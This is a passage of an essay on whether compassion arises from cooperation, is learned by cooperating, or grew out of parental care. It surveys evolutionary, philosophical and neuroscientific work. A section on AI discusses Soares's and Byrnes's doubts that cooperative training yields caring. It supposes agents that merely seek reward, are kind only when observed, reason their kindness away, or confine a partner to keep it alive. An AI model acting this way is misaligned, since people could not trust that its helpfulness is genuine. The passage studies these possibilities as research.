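| **Help that others see** | 9.5 | 9.75 | 9.95 |

As partners become easier to replace, secret help benefits the helper less. Visible help benefits the helper slightly more, but only if observers are likely enough to punish a refusal. Otherwise, it becomes less worthwhile too. Barclay warns that the result may be a superficial kind of cooperation, in which people help for show and then switch partners when the current one is in real trouble.

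An anonymous gift like Ruth's therefore doesn't necessarily show care, since she may be giving only because she needs Tom's help with her roof.

The model implies that partner choice would have favoured sympathy most strongly where people could reject selfish partners but had few good ones to choose from, as might have been the case in small bands. Larger societies offer more replacements, and Barclay predicts that where people change partners easily, they will show more open generosity but less help given discreetly. There is little evidence so far. In a survey of Americans and Japanese that Barclay cites, the ease of changing partners predicted trust in people generally but not intimacy with friends.

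### Emotions that keep favours going

The second route begins with favours that people do return. In *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (1971), Trivers explained how different emotions keep such exchanges going. Sympathy leads people to help those in greatest need, where a small sacrifice does the most good and is likely to bring the most in return. Gratitude leads the recipient to return the favour, especially when the help required a large sacrifice or was badly needed. Anger protects the helper from partners who take without giving. Guilt prompts a cheat to make amends before the partnership breaks up.

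Under the same theory, Trivers expected selection to favour people who could fake sympathy or guilt to get more than they gave, and others who could detect the pretence. If sympathy is tied this closely to exchange, it should also fade when repayment becomes unlikely.

People in the worst trouble are the least likely to be able to return help. Tooby and Cosmides (1996), in *Friendship and the Banker's Paradox*, compare this to a bank's preference for lending to people who don't need the money. If a forager had a fever or a broken leg, a partner who only wanted help in return would help someone else. People who relied on exchange alone would lose help just when their lives depended on it.

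Their solution is to become irreplaceable to a few people. The Center for Evolutionary Psychology's *Is there something more to friendship than reciprocity?* explains that a partner who offers what nobody else can is worth saving even at great sacrifice. Once a friend has a stake in my survival, she is one of the few people who would save me, which gives me a stake in hers. That makes me still more valuable to her, and so on. This cycle could turn an exchange of favours into a friendship in which neither person keeps count.

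Tooby and Cosmides distinguish these true friends from fair-weather friends, who look the same while times are good. In a passage quoted by Skepticblog (2009), they describe a forager with no deeply committed friends as "a hostage to fortune". A forager needs to know which of her friends would stay in bad times, and her friends gain by convincing her that they would.

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions within Reason* (1988) that emotions can commit people to acts that go against their interests at the time, and that being known for such commitments can be an advantage. Someone who would feel terrible about cheating makes a good business partner even when nobody could catch her. She will miss some chances to profit by cheating, but people will offer her partnerships that they wouldn't offer to someone more calculating. This works only if others can tell that she has the emotion.

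*The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* (2021) uses a simple game to show the value of such a commitment. Two players each turn out to be lucky or unlucky. A lucky player gets 3 and an unlucky one gets nothing. If only one is lucky, that player can share, and then both end up with 2. Once the players know their luck, the lucky one does better to keep everything. Before they know it, both would gain by committing themselves to share. With an even and independent chance of luck, each expects 1.5 if nobody shares and 1.75 if both do. So each wants a partner who will share even after turning out to be the only lucky one, rather than a fair-weather friend who would then keep everything.

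### Generosity toward people one may never see again

Reciprocity might also explain some kindness to strangers. In 2011, Andrew Delton, Max Krasnow, Cosmides and Tooby simulated agents who met each partner either once or many times and had only unreliable clues about which it would be. Selection acted on how the agents responded to those clues. The agents evolved to help many partners even when the evidence suggested they would not meet again.

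One of the two possible mistakes is much worse than the other. Suppose Ruth meets a stranger who will return favours if they go on meeting. As before, a lasting exchange is worth 10 to her, while taking the stranger's help once and giving nothing brings her 3. If she wrongly assumes that they won't meet again, she loses 7. If she wrongly assumes that they will, she loses only the 1 she gives up by helping. Let p be the chance of a lasting exchange. Helping is the better choice if 7p is greater than 1 − p, which is true when p is greater than one in eight. Ruth could be 80% sure that she will never see the stranger again and still do better by helping.

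This result removes one reason for treating generosity in one-shot games as an evolutionary puzzle, but it is weaker support for the claim that selection built care. A purely selfish person who understood the odds would help the same strangers, and in the lodger's case Ruth knows that there will be no later meeting. The simulation bears on care only if ancestral humans were so rarely certain about the future that selection gave them a general liking for helping, which certainty doesn't now eliminate. Barclay suggests that anonymous kindness may instead come from a psychology that evolved to protect partners in whom people have a stake. That kindness should weaken when the partner becomes replaceable, whereas a general liking for helping should weaken when discovery becomes impossible.

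### How dependence and exchange combine

The two routes overlap more than their histories suggest. Barclay (2020), in *Reciprocity creates a stake in one's partner*, asks why people make sacrifices for friends who can't repay them or will never know, and answers that regular exchange makes each friend valuable to the other, so each gains by keeping the other alive, beyond any particular favour owed. *New paper* (2023), a blog post on the evolution of helping, uses the same reasoning to argue that biologists should stop treating the two routes as alternatives. Saving a friend's life keeps her able to return favours, makes her more willing to return them, and preserves whatever else she does that happens to be useful, such as noticing predators.

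Dependence and reciprocity may still differ in importance. *Social bond dynamics and the evolution of helping* (2024) models individuals who form bonds and help each other to survive. Even in groups of two, where each depends most on the other, very little helping evolved without reciprocity, but substantial helping evolved with it. This counts against the idea that dependence alone would have been enough, at least under the model's assumptions. The result might be different for a group whose members can't get food at all without each other.

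### Why care would beat calculation

Everything so far explains why helping a partner can benefit the helper. A shrewd egoist could work this out, and she would feed an irreplaceable companion, look after her reputation and give strangers the benefit of the doubt. She would also stop helping when it no longer benefited her, which ought to give her an advantage over someone who cared.

The philosopher Armin Schulz argues that an egoist has to spend time and attention working out whether helping someone will bring a return. Each time someone needs help, the egoist must judge how useful that person will be, how likely they are to repay and who might be watching, and may get this wrong. Someone who simply wants the other person to be well can skip these questions.

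An example shows when this saving would be enough. Suppose a hunter has ten chances to help her companions. Helping brings her a net gain of 2 on nine of them and a loss of 1 on the tenth. If she always helps, she gains 17. If she works out the right answer every time, she gains 18, minus the effort of ten calculations. Caring therefore leaves her better off if each calculation takes effort worth more than 0.1. If helping benefited her on only five of the ten occasions, she would gain 5 by always helping and 10 by calculating perfectly, so each calculation would have to take effort worth more than 0.5. Schulz's argument therefore supports caring about people when helping them nearly always benefits the helper, and calculating about everyone else. Schulz does not conclude that selection made people completely altruistic.

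The argument has a gap, because a simple habit would also save the effort of calculating. The hunter could have evolved a rule of feeding any companion who looks hungry, much as gulls remove pale objects with frilly edges from their nests. A desire is more flexible than a habit. Someone who wants her companion to recover will look for medicine, keep him warm or stop feeding him if the food makes him ill. But she might want his recovery only as a means to her own meals, and keep wanting it without reconsidering why. Schulz's argument is good evidence that people would not calculate every return afresh, but weaker evidence that their concern for partners is an ultimate desire.

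The other argument is that partners look for sincerity, and that real concern is the most reliable way to show it. Someone who is pretending has to remember to look worried and may be caught off guard. Barclay suggests several signs people could use to judge sincerity. One is help that was meant to be secret but comes out by accident. Another is a willingness to give up other options, for example by moving in together or sharing secrets that would make it harder to leave. People might also judge someone by whether her previous partners did better than her visible help would explain.

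Tomasello and colleagues similarly say that the best way to appear a good partner is to be one, and that people who have hunted together can't fake being one. The argument is convincing for skill and effort, which a companion sees on every hunt, but less so for concern, which he may not be able to check until he is badly hurt and it is too late to find someone else.

The sharing game shows how many conditions must hold for caring to evolve out of cooperation. Suppose some players care and always share when only they are lucky, while others pretend to care and never share. If each player has an even chance of being lucky, these are a player's expected payoffs.

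| | Partner cares | Partner pretends |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cares** | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| **Player pretends** | 2 | 1.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma again. Pretenders do better than carers with either kind of partner, so caring can spread only if carers are much more likely than pretenders to find a caring partner. With these figures, the gap has to be more than 50 percentage points. If carers get a caring partner 80% of the time, for example, they do better only if pretenders get one less than 30% of the time. The threshold would be different with other figures. Friends who have known each other for years may be able to meet a high threshold, but strangers who have just met probably can't.

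### When the partner is no longer useful

If the companion's broken ankle healed so badly that he could never hunt again, the hunter would no longer have a stake in his welfare. But if she cares about him, her concern should remain. A theory that derives compassion from cooperation has to explain how a motive that selection favoured for its benefits could persist once those benefits are gone.

Recent work suggests that people are good at noticing how their fortunes are tied to other people's. In *Psychological Adaptations for Fitness Interdependence Underlie Cooperation Across Human Ecologies*, Syme and Balliet (2024) argue that humans evolved to judge four features of a situation: how far the two parties' interests agree, how much each one's outcome depends on the other, which has more power, and whether they need to coordinate. People infer these features from signals and cues under uncertainty,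 and use them to decide whether to work together, bargain, give way or defect.

Syme and Balliet cite a 2023 model by Colnaghi and colleagues, in which selection favours the ability to infer shared fate if shared fate varies enough to make inferring it worth the effort. Schulz's argument involves the same trade-off: a fixed concern for partners would be enough if they were nearly always valuable, but repeated checking would be better if their value kept changing. Syme and Balliet think that human relationships were, and are, highly varied, which favours checking and makes it harder to explain concern that doesn't depend on a partner's value.

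They also emphasise that people who know that others depend on them can use this as leverage. A hunter with the only good spear may demand a larger share of the meat from companions who can't manage without him, and he may have little stake in them. Dependence gives the weak a reason to look after the strong, whereas compassion usually goes to people who are suffering, and often nobody depends on them.

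Pleasant and Barclay, in *Mutual Cooperation Gives You a Stake in Your Partner's Welfare*, tested how closely people's help depends on their stake in a partner. Participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and sometimes had an anonymous chance to help the other player. They were more willing to pay to keep a cooperative partner in the game than to only increase the partner's earnings, and less willing to save a partner if a good replacement was available. Someone who cared about the partner would also have wanted her to earn more, so most of this help looks strategic. But the players were partners in an experiment, and the spiral that Tooby and Cosmides describe takes much longer to develop. The result is better evidence that stakes matter early in a relationship than that friends of twenty years help each other for the same reason.

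Caring could outlast a stake for several reasons. The mind may respond to cues that used to go with a stake, such as a familiar face or a long history of shared meals, and those cues remain after the injury. Tomasello and colleagues describe a related theory, the big mistake hypothesis, which holds that people today are kind to strangers because their instincts evolved in small groups of relatives and acquaintances. A partner's usefulness is also hard to judge. If injured hunters often recovered, or turned out to be good at making spears, those who gave up on them too soon would have lost more than those who kept helping. And if few people survived long after becoming permanently useless, selection would have had little chance to remove concern for them.

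Frank argues that persistence has a function, whereas the reasons above treat it as an error, a precaution or something too rare to matter. A friend's commitment is valuable because it doesn't lapse when I become a burden, and the best evidence that it won't is how she treats someone who is already a burden. If the hunter goes on feeding her lame companion for years, her other companions learn that she would do the same for them, though this is weaker evidence than they realise if she does it only while they are watching. Selection could then favour genuine concern that doesn't depend on returns, provided that people could tell it from pretence often enough and that the partners it attracted were worth more than the food given away.

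## The view that caring can be learned by cooperating

Natural selection could lead people to care about their partners over thousands of generations, but if people can also learn to care by cooperating, that change has to happen within a single lifetime. Ruth, who started bringing Tom dinner because she wanted help with her roof, would have to end up wanting him to be well even if she never needed his help again. Philosophers and psychologists have described several ways this might happen, and some writers on AI think a machine could change in a similar way.

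### When a means becomes an end

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill used money to show how people can come to want for its own sake something they first wanted only as a means. Money is no more desirable in itself than a heap of pebbles, and people first want it for what it buys. But they associate it so strongly with those things that some come to want the money itself, even as they lose interest in spending it. Mill thought virtue could develop in the same way. People at first behave well to gain pleasure or avoid pain, and later they value behaving well in itself.

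Mill also thought cooperation changes what people feel. People who work together share an aim, so they feel, at least for a time, that the others' interests are their own. He expected this feeling to strengthen as societies became more equal, because equals can live together only if everyone's interests count.

Mill's theory of motivation fits badly with these observations. He held that people desire nothing except happiness, and said that money had become part of the miser's happiness. In the *Hedonism* chapter of *Principia Ethica*, G. E. Moore called this a glaring contradiction, because someone who wants money for itself wants something other than pleasure. But Mill could be right about how desires change even if he was wrong that they all aim at happiness.

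The miser example has another limitation. A miser wants to have money, but he doesn't want the money to flourish. If Ruth's motives changed in the same way, she might come to love cooking for people, or being someone the neighbours rely on. She would then have a new ultimate desire, but it wouldn't be for Tom's welfare.

The psychologist Gordon Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, gave an example that comes closer to care. A young mother who did not want her child looks after him because she fears the neighbours' criticism or the law, or hopes he will support her in old age. With practice the burden becomes a joy. Years later the child may be a criminal who is using up her money, and the neighbours may criticise her for indulging him, but she stands by him even though none of her original reasons is left.

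Allport called this functional autonomy. A motive grows out of earlier ones and then no longer depends on them, as a grown tree no longer depends on its seed. A banker who once went to sea to earn a living may still long for the sea, and a good craftsman can't bring himself to do a slipshod job even when it would pay better. Allport also cited experiments in which rats that had learned a habit when hungry often repeated it when full, and others kept scratching their ears long after an irritation had healed.

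The rats show only that behaviour can outlast the reason for it. Mill noted that people, too, keep doing things out of habit when they no longer desire them, and a habit is less flexible than a wish for someone's welfare. The mother's devotion is harder to explain as habit, but Allport offered her as a familiar type, not a case he had studied. Her attachment to her child may also have been innate but slow to appear.

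The psychologist William McDougall objected that if skills could become motives, people should feel a stronger urge to walk or get dressed as they get better at it. Allport replied that only unfinished activities drive people. A child learning to walk does it for its own sake, but an adult walks to get somewhere. Art, science and love remain motives because nobody perfects them. By this reasoning, a routine exchange of favours would soon become automatic, whereas looking after someone whose needs keep changing might become a lasting concern. But Allport used the same principle to explain phobias and prisoners who come to love their shackles, so rivalry could presumably also continue after its original cause is gone.

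### Answering good intentions

In *A Theory of Justice*, the philosopher John Rawls (1999) explains why a person might come to desire another's good. He proposes three psychological laws, each describing a tendency that other influences can outweigh. Under the first, a child comes to love parents who evidently love him and act for his good. Under the second, when people who have formed such attachments join others in an arrangement that everyone knows to be fair, they develop friendly feelings and trust toward the others as those others show that they mean to do their share. Under the third, people with both kinds of attachment acquire a sense of justice when they see that fair institutions benefit them and those they care about.

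Rawls says these laws describe changes in people's final ends, that is, their ultimate desires. The child does not love his parents as a means to being looked after. He could pretend to love them for that purpose, but then his original desires would not have changed.

A trader values a partner for what the partner provides, but in Rawls's account the partner's reasons for providing it matter too. Tom gets the same dinners from Ruth and Daniel, so as a trader he should value both neighbours equally. According to Rawls, he should become fonder of Daniel once he learns why each of them provided the dinners, because people tend to care about those who wish them well.

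Rawls contrasts his laws with a simpler one, that equals become friendlier the more often they interact in a common task. He thinks this law has a very limited scope because it leaves out whether the arrangement is fair. Researchers could compare the two by keeping contact and gains equal and varying only whether partners seemed to mean well. If people became equally fond of both kinds of partner, Rawls would be wrong about the importance of intention.

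His account also makes it harder for strategic cooperation to turn into care. If Ruth and Tom each know that the other is only trading, neither sees any goodwill to respond to. The second law requires less. Partners only have to show that they intend to keep to fair rules, so honest trading might be enough to make them friends. But that law applies only to people who have already learned to love. Under the first law, they learn this from parents who loved them first, so on his view cooperation extends care that began in the family.

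The third law extends beyond people's friends, but it produces a sense of justice. Rawls points out that no citizen is a friend to all the others, and says their acceptance of shared principles unites them. Someone might therefore support a fair sickness benefit for the lodger upstairs without feeling anything for her.

Rawls offered the laws as a sketch, to help show that a just society would be stable. He thought creatures who answered love with hate would have died out. This is a reason to expect some tendency to respond in kind, but it isn't evidence that his laws build on each other in the order he proposed.

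### What partners learn from shared success

Rawls denied that his laws were merely principles of reinforcement, but he accepted that a fuller account would include conditioning. In instrumental conditioning, a reward makes the behaviour that led to it more frequent. In classical conditioning, a signal that regularly accompanies something pleasant becomes pleasant too. Rawls thought classical conditioning was especially likely to shape feelings. The psychologist Justin Aronfreed used conditioning to explain how people come to value helping. In his account, another person's joy or relief becomes rewarding because it has repeatedly accompanied one's own.

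Two hypothetical fishermen, Ben and Amos, launch a boat through heavy surf every morning. Each time the boat gets clear, Ben feels relieved and sees the relief on Amos's face. At first he cares only about the boat. After enough launches, Amos's relief pleases him in itself, and Amos's alarm upsets him because it has often come just before trouble. Ben then has a reason to ease Amos's worries on shore too, and may learn how to do it. If other people's faces affect him the same way, he also has a reason to help them.

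A standard way to model this kind of learning is to let V be the value that Amos's relief has for Ben, starting at 0 and rising toward a maximum of 1. If each successful launch closes a fifth of the remaining gap, then after n launches

V = 1 − 0.8ⁿ.

V is 0.67 after five launches and 0.89 after ten. Suppose the men then sell the boat, and Ben still sees Amos's relief but no longer gains anything himself. If V loses a fifth of its value each time, it falls to 0.29 after five times and 0.10 after ten. The figures are invented, but the decline matters because care ought to survive the end of the partnership. Allport noted that a simple conditioned response dies out unless something occasionally reinforces it, although a single accident or bereavement can leave a lifelong fear. Conditioning could therefore start Ben's concern for Amos, but something else would probably have to sustain it, such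 as affection for a man who has shown that he means well.

What people learn also depends on how their fortunes are linked. The table shows what a person would experience when a partner or rival has certain feelings.

| | The other looks pleased | The other looks distressed |
|---|---|---|
| **Working for a shared prize** | Own gain | Own loss |
| **Competing for one prize** | Own loss | Own gain |
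| **Taking turns with favours** | Own sacrifice now, return later | Own sacrifice may be needed soon |

The same process that made Ben glad for Amos would teach competitors to dislike a rival's joy and welcome his disappointment. A footballer may learn both lessons in one afternoon, so playing in a team might teach him to feel for his teammates without making him kinder to strangers.

If people learn fellow feeling through conditioning, the fishermen, who work together, should grow fond of each other faster than two neighbours who take turns doing favours of the same value. Ruth sees Tom's pleasure just when she has given up her evening, and he may not mend her roof until spring.

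Shared failure is a less reliable way to learn to care than shared relief. When the two men fail together, Ben may learn that Amos's alarm means trouble for Ben. This could produce only personal distress, which people can escape by leaving, as some of the women did in Batson's experiment with Elaine. When danger passes for both men at once, Ben learns that the end of Amos's distress is pleasant, which gives him a reason to bring it about. But he may want only to see Amos look relieved, in which case he would be satisfied if Amos hid his troubles well.

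The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that empathy is learned. If she is right, experiences like Ben's might help build a person's capacity to share feelings, as well as directing it toward a partner. Sharing someone's feelings is still not the same as wanting to help them. Heyes's view also bears on whether machines could learn to care, because a common objection to that idea assumes that evolution built empathy into the primate brain.

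### The case for machines

In reinforcement learning, developers train an AI agent by rewarding some of its actions, as in instrumental conditioning. An agent that always worked with the same partner could do well by learning that partner's habits. An agent with thousands of partners who wanted different things would do better by finding out what each one needed and helping them get it. If an agent's means can turn into ends, as money did for Mill's miser, it might come to value its partners' success in itself and go on helping when the rewards stopped.

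In *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), Nate Soares describes a version of this argument before rejecting it. He tentatively attributes it to Divia Eden, John Wentworth and the advocates of shard theory, which explains human values by what people learn from rewards during their lives. On this view, a young mind surrounded by others with their own desires may have only a few good ways to grow up, and making kindness a core goal may be a common one. The evidence offered is that people without a conscience have not taken over the human population, because others often see through them.

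Training an agent with a large variety of partners would rule out many simple strategies, such as always fetching food, but not the strategy of doing whatever earns reward. As long as helping always increases the agent's reward, an agent that wants reward and one that cares about its partners will behave alike, and training will reinforce both equally. Developers could add partners who can never return the help, so that reciprocity alone would not be enough to succeed. But if they also rewarded the agent for helping those partners, an agent that wanted only reward would help them too.

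### Kindness as an accident of evolution

Soares's first objection is that kindness is only one way to become a trusted ally. An AI could earn the same trust with a record of honesty, or by letting others inspect how it thinks. This objection is convincing against the claim that social training must produce kindness, but it does not show how often such training would.

Human kindness also has many details that could have been different, such as how far people adopt others' goals, how long their patience lasts and which kinds of cheating they notice. Soares expects that a very different mind would settle these details in ways we might not recognise as kind. It might also become corrupt under conditions that nobody knew to guard against, much as power corrupts people.

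His third objection is that people may understand others with the same mental machinery they use to understand themselves, so imagining another's pain can cause some pain of their own. *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares, develops this idea. Someone who sees a rock fall on another person's toe may wince. Early humans needed to predict friends and enemies, and they could use their own brains as a model because other people's were similar. An AI has no toes or pain nerves and doesn't start with a humanlike brain, so it has to learn about people from the outside. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore doubt that raising an AI like a child would give it a child's values.

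They add that culture helped make kindness universal. Christian belief in the equal standing of all souls helped end most slavery, and they doubt that every route would have led people to the same result. They think universal kindness might be rare even among intelligent aliens, but still much more likely in them than in an AI trained on artificial tasks and on predicting human text.

If Heyes is right, the objection about mental structure is weaker, because experience could create the link between one's own pain and another's without it being inherited. Ben's reaction to Amos also depended on shared outcomes, which an AI and its partners could have. But people bring similar bodies and feelings to those experiences. An AI might learn that a cry means lower reward and become very good at preventing cries without caring about the pain.

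Soares's last objection is that an AI might lose its kindness by thinking about it. It might be kind toward particular people but draw ruthless conclusions from game theory, then notice the conflict and decide the theory is right. Or it might be kind only when a smiling person is in front of its camera. On noticing this, it could extend its kindness to people it can't see or give it up altogether. Mill had a similar worry about human education. He thought artificial moral associations would give way to "the dissolving force of analysis" unless they matched a natural feeling. He believed people have such a feeling, a desire for unity with others, but an AI might not have it.

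Steven Byrnes, who studies the innate drives behind human social feelings, has a different objection. In a cooperative equilibrium, each agent does best by cooperating as long as the others do too. Byrnes thinks such an equilibrium could be useful if some AIs already cared about people, but would not make an AI start caring. He sees indifference as the default. Few people care whether a tree has an odd or even number of leaves, and he thinks an AI could be just as indifferent to human suffering. A reader commenting on *The curious case of pretty good human inner outer alignment* attributes human niceness to repeated dealings among neighbours with similar strategies. A powerful AI would have little reason to think its choices were linked to ours in this way.

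Byrnes's point defeats the claim that good incentives are enough, since the shrewd egoist responds to incentives as well as anyone. It is less decisive against the claim that caring can be learned. An equilibrium describes which behaviour benefits an agent, but training towards that equilibrium might also change what the agent wants, depending on how it learns.

### Building a drive to care

People who are more hopeful about machines mostly agree with Soares that rerunning something like human evolution would be a bad plan. In a comment on *Niceness is unnatural*, a reviewer of the shard theory posts argues that designers don't need to. Anyone who understood how the human mind produces kindness could try to build the relevant parts without repeating the evolution that shaped them. If empathy depends on using the same machinery to understand oneself and others, designers would have to include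 that machinery.

The reviewer also expects an agent that values altruism, and approves of valuing it, to avoid changes that would remove that value. This answers only part of Soares's worry about reflection, because the dangerous period is before the agent approves of its own kindness. The reviewer admits that a value would probably be hard to preserve through that period.

Byrnes also favours studying the innate drives that make people feel for one another. He thinks copying them exactly into an AI would almost certainly be a bad plan, partly because they may depend on having a human body and growing up in a human family. Once researchers understood the drives, they could adapt them or find another way to get the same result.

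A related proposal starts from the urge to look after one's young. Developers would first reward a simulated agent for surviving. They would then add a weaker agent and reward the first only for keeping the second alive. If the first agent seemed to care, they would look inside it for the mechanism responsible, then try to rebuild that mechanism and direct it toward people. However, survival time is a crude measure of welfare, and the first agent might maximise it by locking up the weaker one to keep it safe.

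These proposals describe ways to make machines care, but they do not show that cooperation would do it. The survival proposal relies on one-way dependence, and the others rely on copying or adapting human drives. If one of them worked where ordinary cooperative training failed, that would be evidence against the view that caring comes from cooperating.

### What would settle the question

The most useful experiment would train otherwise identical agents to cooperate, compete or work alone. Each would then meet an unfamiliar partner in trouble, when helping would lower its own score and could never benefit it later. If the agents trained to cooperate helped more than the others, found new ways to help and kept helping over many such cases, that would be evidence that they had learned more than a strategy. If they stopped as soon as they could tell that helping no longer benefited them, Byrnes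 and Soares would have the better explanation.

A second test would check whether an agent values its partner's welfare or only the signs of it. The agent could choose between a treatment that makes the partner better but leaves it looking miserable and one that only makes it smile. Choosing the second would suggest that conditioning had attached value to the signs. Researchers could also compare agents that use the same machinery to represent themselves and others with agents that don't. If only the first kind learned to care, that would support the objection about mental structure, while similar results in both would weaken it.

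Language models complicate such experiments because they have already learned from human writing, which contains much compassion. Byrnes attributes most of current models' good behaviour to imitation of that writing, and expects imitation to matter less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. A model that helps a partner who can offer nothing in return might have done so before cooperative training, so researchers would need to test it both before and after. To answer Soares's worry about reflection, they would also need to test it after it had thought about why it helps and whether to keep helping.

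## The view that caring began with parents and their young

A rival view holds that concern for others began with care for helpless young, which mammals were providing long before any human hunted with a partner. On this view, parents evolved to respond to their infants' distress, and the response later spread to other individuals. Creatures that already cared about each other could then cooperate in ways that creatures that only traded benefits could not, so compassion would be a starting point for cooperation.

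This view has the obvious advantage of explaining concern for someone who can't help in return. Infants couldn't return favours, but parents who fed them still gained descendants. A hunter's concern for her companion, by contrast, had to last beyond his usefulness before it could become compassion.

### From a cry to a rescue

In *Compassion: From Its Evolution to a Psychotherapy* (2020), the clinical psychologist Paul Gilbert describes caring as an evolved rule: if another shows distress or need, try to relieve it. He says it has the same form as the rules that make animals run from predators or approach food, with a way of detecting a signal and a suitable response to it. Even some fish follow such a rule. For about two weeks, a male stickleback guards his nest, fans fresh water over the eggs and fetches back any young that stray.

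Gilbert thinks caring became compassion only when humans could understand that others have minds and can suffer. People care for gardens and treasured objects without feeling compassion for them. Gilbert treats cooperation as a separate motive with a different focus.

*Stress leads to prosocial action in immediate need situations* summarises the psychologist Stephanie Preston's proposed model of how the caring rule works in the brain. Rodents that have never had young tend to avoid newborns. The hormones of pregnancy and birth make them approach pups instead, and getting used to pups can have the same effect in virgin females and even in males. A region of the hypothalamus called the medial preoptic area is critical for fetching back a pup that strays. It works with reward circuits, so calming the pup can itself be rewarding, which makes the carer more likely to respond next time.

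Ben the fisherman came to enjoy his partner's relief because it kept coming with his own. Preston's model doesn't need a shared prize, because the carer's brain already treats an infant's relief as rewarding. There is some evidence of a similar process in adults. *From Oxytocin to Compassion* (Kucerova, Levit-Binnun and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which people listened to others tell true stories of their own suffering. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, predicted when listeners felt more caring and whether they gave money.

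The hormone oxytocin contributes to birth and bonding. *Oxytocin and the Neurobiology of Prosocial Behavior*, a review, reports that giving people oxytocin through the nose increased their preference for infant faces and made women more responsive to crying. Kucerova and colleagues argue that oxytocin mainly makes social signals more noticeable. This does not necessarily lead to compassion, since someone who notices a cry sooner may comfort the child, leave the room or shout at it. In one experiment, oxytocin made people more attentive to signs of mortal danger and more anxious. Other studies did not find the expected effects.

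In *Neural correlates of adversity-overcoming pup rescue behavior in female mice*, Prokofeva, Shibamiya and colleagues (2026) tested whether mice would cross water to rescue pups that were not their own. They compared ten mothers with ten virgin females that had lived with the mothers and had experience of pups. The researchers put three pups on the far side of a pool that was either dry or filled with water to a depth of 3 mm or 20 mm. Mice dislike water, so the deeper pool was a stronger deterrent.

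The virgins did about as well as the mothers when the pool was dry and better when it was deepest, although they were clumsier and often dropped the pups. In another test, with pups shut inside tubes, every virgin that opened both tubes also carried pups back, so it wasn't the tubes themselves that attracted them.

The virgins were not necessarily more caring than the mothers. They were also quicker to enter the pool when there were no pups on the other side, so they may just have minded the water less. In the deepest water, six virgins and five mothers retrieved pups, a small difference. But both groups crossed more readily when there were pups to reach. The experiment shows that giving birth and being related to the young are not necessary for a difficult rescue, at least among animals used to pups.

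### Whether a parent wants the child's welfare or her own relief

If soothing a child rewards the parent, an egoist can say that the parent does it for the reward. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson tried to answer this in *Unto Others* (1998) by asking which kind of parent natural selection would favour.

They compare a parent who wants her child to be well for the child's own sake with one who ultimately wants only pleasure and freedom from pain. When the first parent sees that her child is in danger, she has a reason to act. The second must also be upset by the danger, or expect to be, and believe that helping will make her feel better. Either of these extra steps can fail. She might be too tired to feel much, or find an easier way to feel better, as Batson's distressed participants did when they could go home.

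Suppose an altruistic parent and a pleasure-seeking parent each notice nine in ten of the dangers to their young. The altruist acts on every danger she notices, so she helps 90% of the time. The pleasure-seeker acts only when a danger upsets her. If she is upset by nine in ten of the dangers she notices, she helps 81% of the time. Over many generations, that difference could matter a great deal.

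However, the altruist's concern might lapse too. If it failed one time in ten, she would help no more often than the pleasure-seeker. A parent with both motives would help more often than either. If the motives failed independently, both would fail together only one time in a hundred, so she would help in 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, of cases. Sober and Wilson similarly conclude that selection probably gave people an ultimate desire for their children's welfare alongside selfish ones.

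The philosopher Stephen Stich objected in 2007 that selection could have made the pleasure-seeking parent just as reliable at rescuing her child, even though she would still be an egoist. Sober and Wilson assume that experience might overturn her belief about what will make her feel better. But she might have an innate belief that looking after her child is best for her, cut off from the rest of her reasoning so that no evidence could change it. She could also act to prevent a pain she expects to feel later, without being upset first.

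Stich's reply shows that reliability alone can't refute egoism. Piccinini and Schulz (2018), in *The Ways of Altruism*, also point out that an organism can decide whether to help another in more ways than most people recognise. Selection can only act on variation that exists, and nobody knows whether early parents varied in their ultimate desires, in fixed beliefs of Stich's kind, or in both. Sober and Wilson can fairly answer that a belief no evidence can change is a roundabout way to produce what a direct desire would. That makes their account more plausible but doesn't prove it, because evolution has produced plenty of roundabout mechanisms.

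The argument is stronger for parents than for hunting partners. A hunting partner who goes lame may never be useful again, but a lame child is still the parent's own, so the saving in effort that Schulz describes more clearly favours a fixed concern for the child. A parent's concern for her child is a likely place for an ultimate desire for another's welfare to have evolved, if one evolved at all, but it doesn't imply that she cares about other people's children.

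### How the response could spread

Knowing whose child is crying is only part of what parents respond to. According to *The Parental Care Motivational System and Why It Matters (for Everyone)*, all normally developing people have the mechanisms that regulate parental care, whether or not they have children, and superficial cues such as a childlike appearance can trigger them. *Altruistic responses to the most vulnerable involve sensorimotor processes* cites evidence that people give more attention and help to babies and adults with babyish features than to mature-looking people. This tendency would also explain why Batson's participants felt more concern for Kayla when she was a child or a puppy than when she was a fellow student.

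Preston extends the model to people who run into burning buildings or jump into icy water to save strangers. A drowning adult is helpless, visibly distressed and needs immediate help, much like a pup outside the nest. If the model is right, such emergencies should move people more than a quiet need that lasts for months. People would help the lodger upstairs if she screamed on the stairs, but they might be slow to bring her dinner.

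Goetz and colleagues support the parental account with evidence that people in very different cultures use similar touch and sounds to comfort relatives and non-relatives. They also give two other reasons why compassion may have spread. First, compassionate people make attractive mates because they are likely to look after their children. Across several cultures, young people ranked kindness or good character as the quality they most wanted in a mate. These preferences are only indirect evidence of how people chose mates in the distant past, though. Goetz and colleagues also suggest that compassionate partners are more faithful, but they admit that nobody has tested this.

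The other reason is partner choice among non-relatives, which favours compassionate people. Goetz and colleagues note that children with more empathy and compassion have richer networks of friends, though having friends may also make children more compassionate. In this argument, cooperation can give an advantage to people whose parental feelings already extend a little beyond their families, so it doesn't have to create concern from nothing.

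But help for the injured can also evolve without parental care as its model. Gilbert mentions termite-hunting ants that carry injured nestmates home from a raid. About 80% of those they rescue recover, compared with 10% of those left behind, and the survivors go back to work. The ants have the kind of stake in each other that Roberts described, and their behaviour does not require compassion. So it is risky to infer a parental origin whenever one animal rescues another.

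### Why care for one's own may stop there

The most serious objection to the parental account is that parents are selective. Prokofeva and colleagues mention that rodent mothers take risks to protect their pups by attacking intruding males. Gilbert points out that people spend huge resources on their own children while thousands of other children die every day for lack of food, clean water or simple vaccines. A parent who responded to every infant's cry would have less for her own, so natural selection should usually have limited the response to her own young. Kucerova and colleagues also cite studies in which oxytocin reduced cooperation and increased envy and aggression when people were competing or dealing with outsiders.

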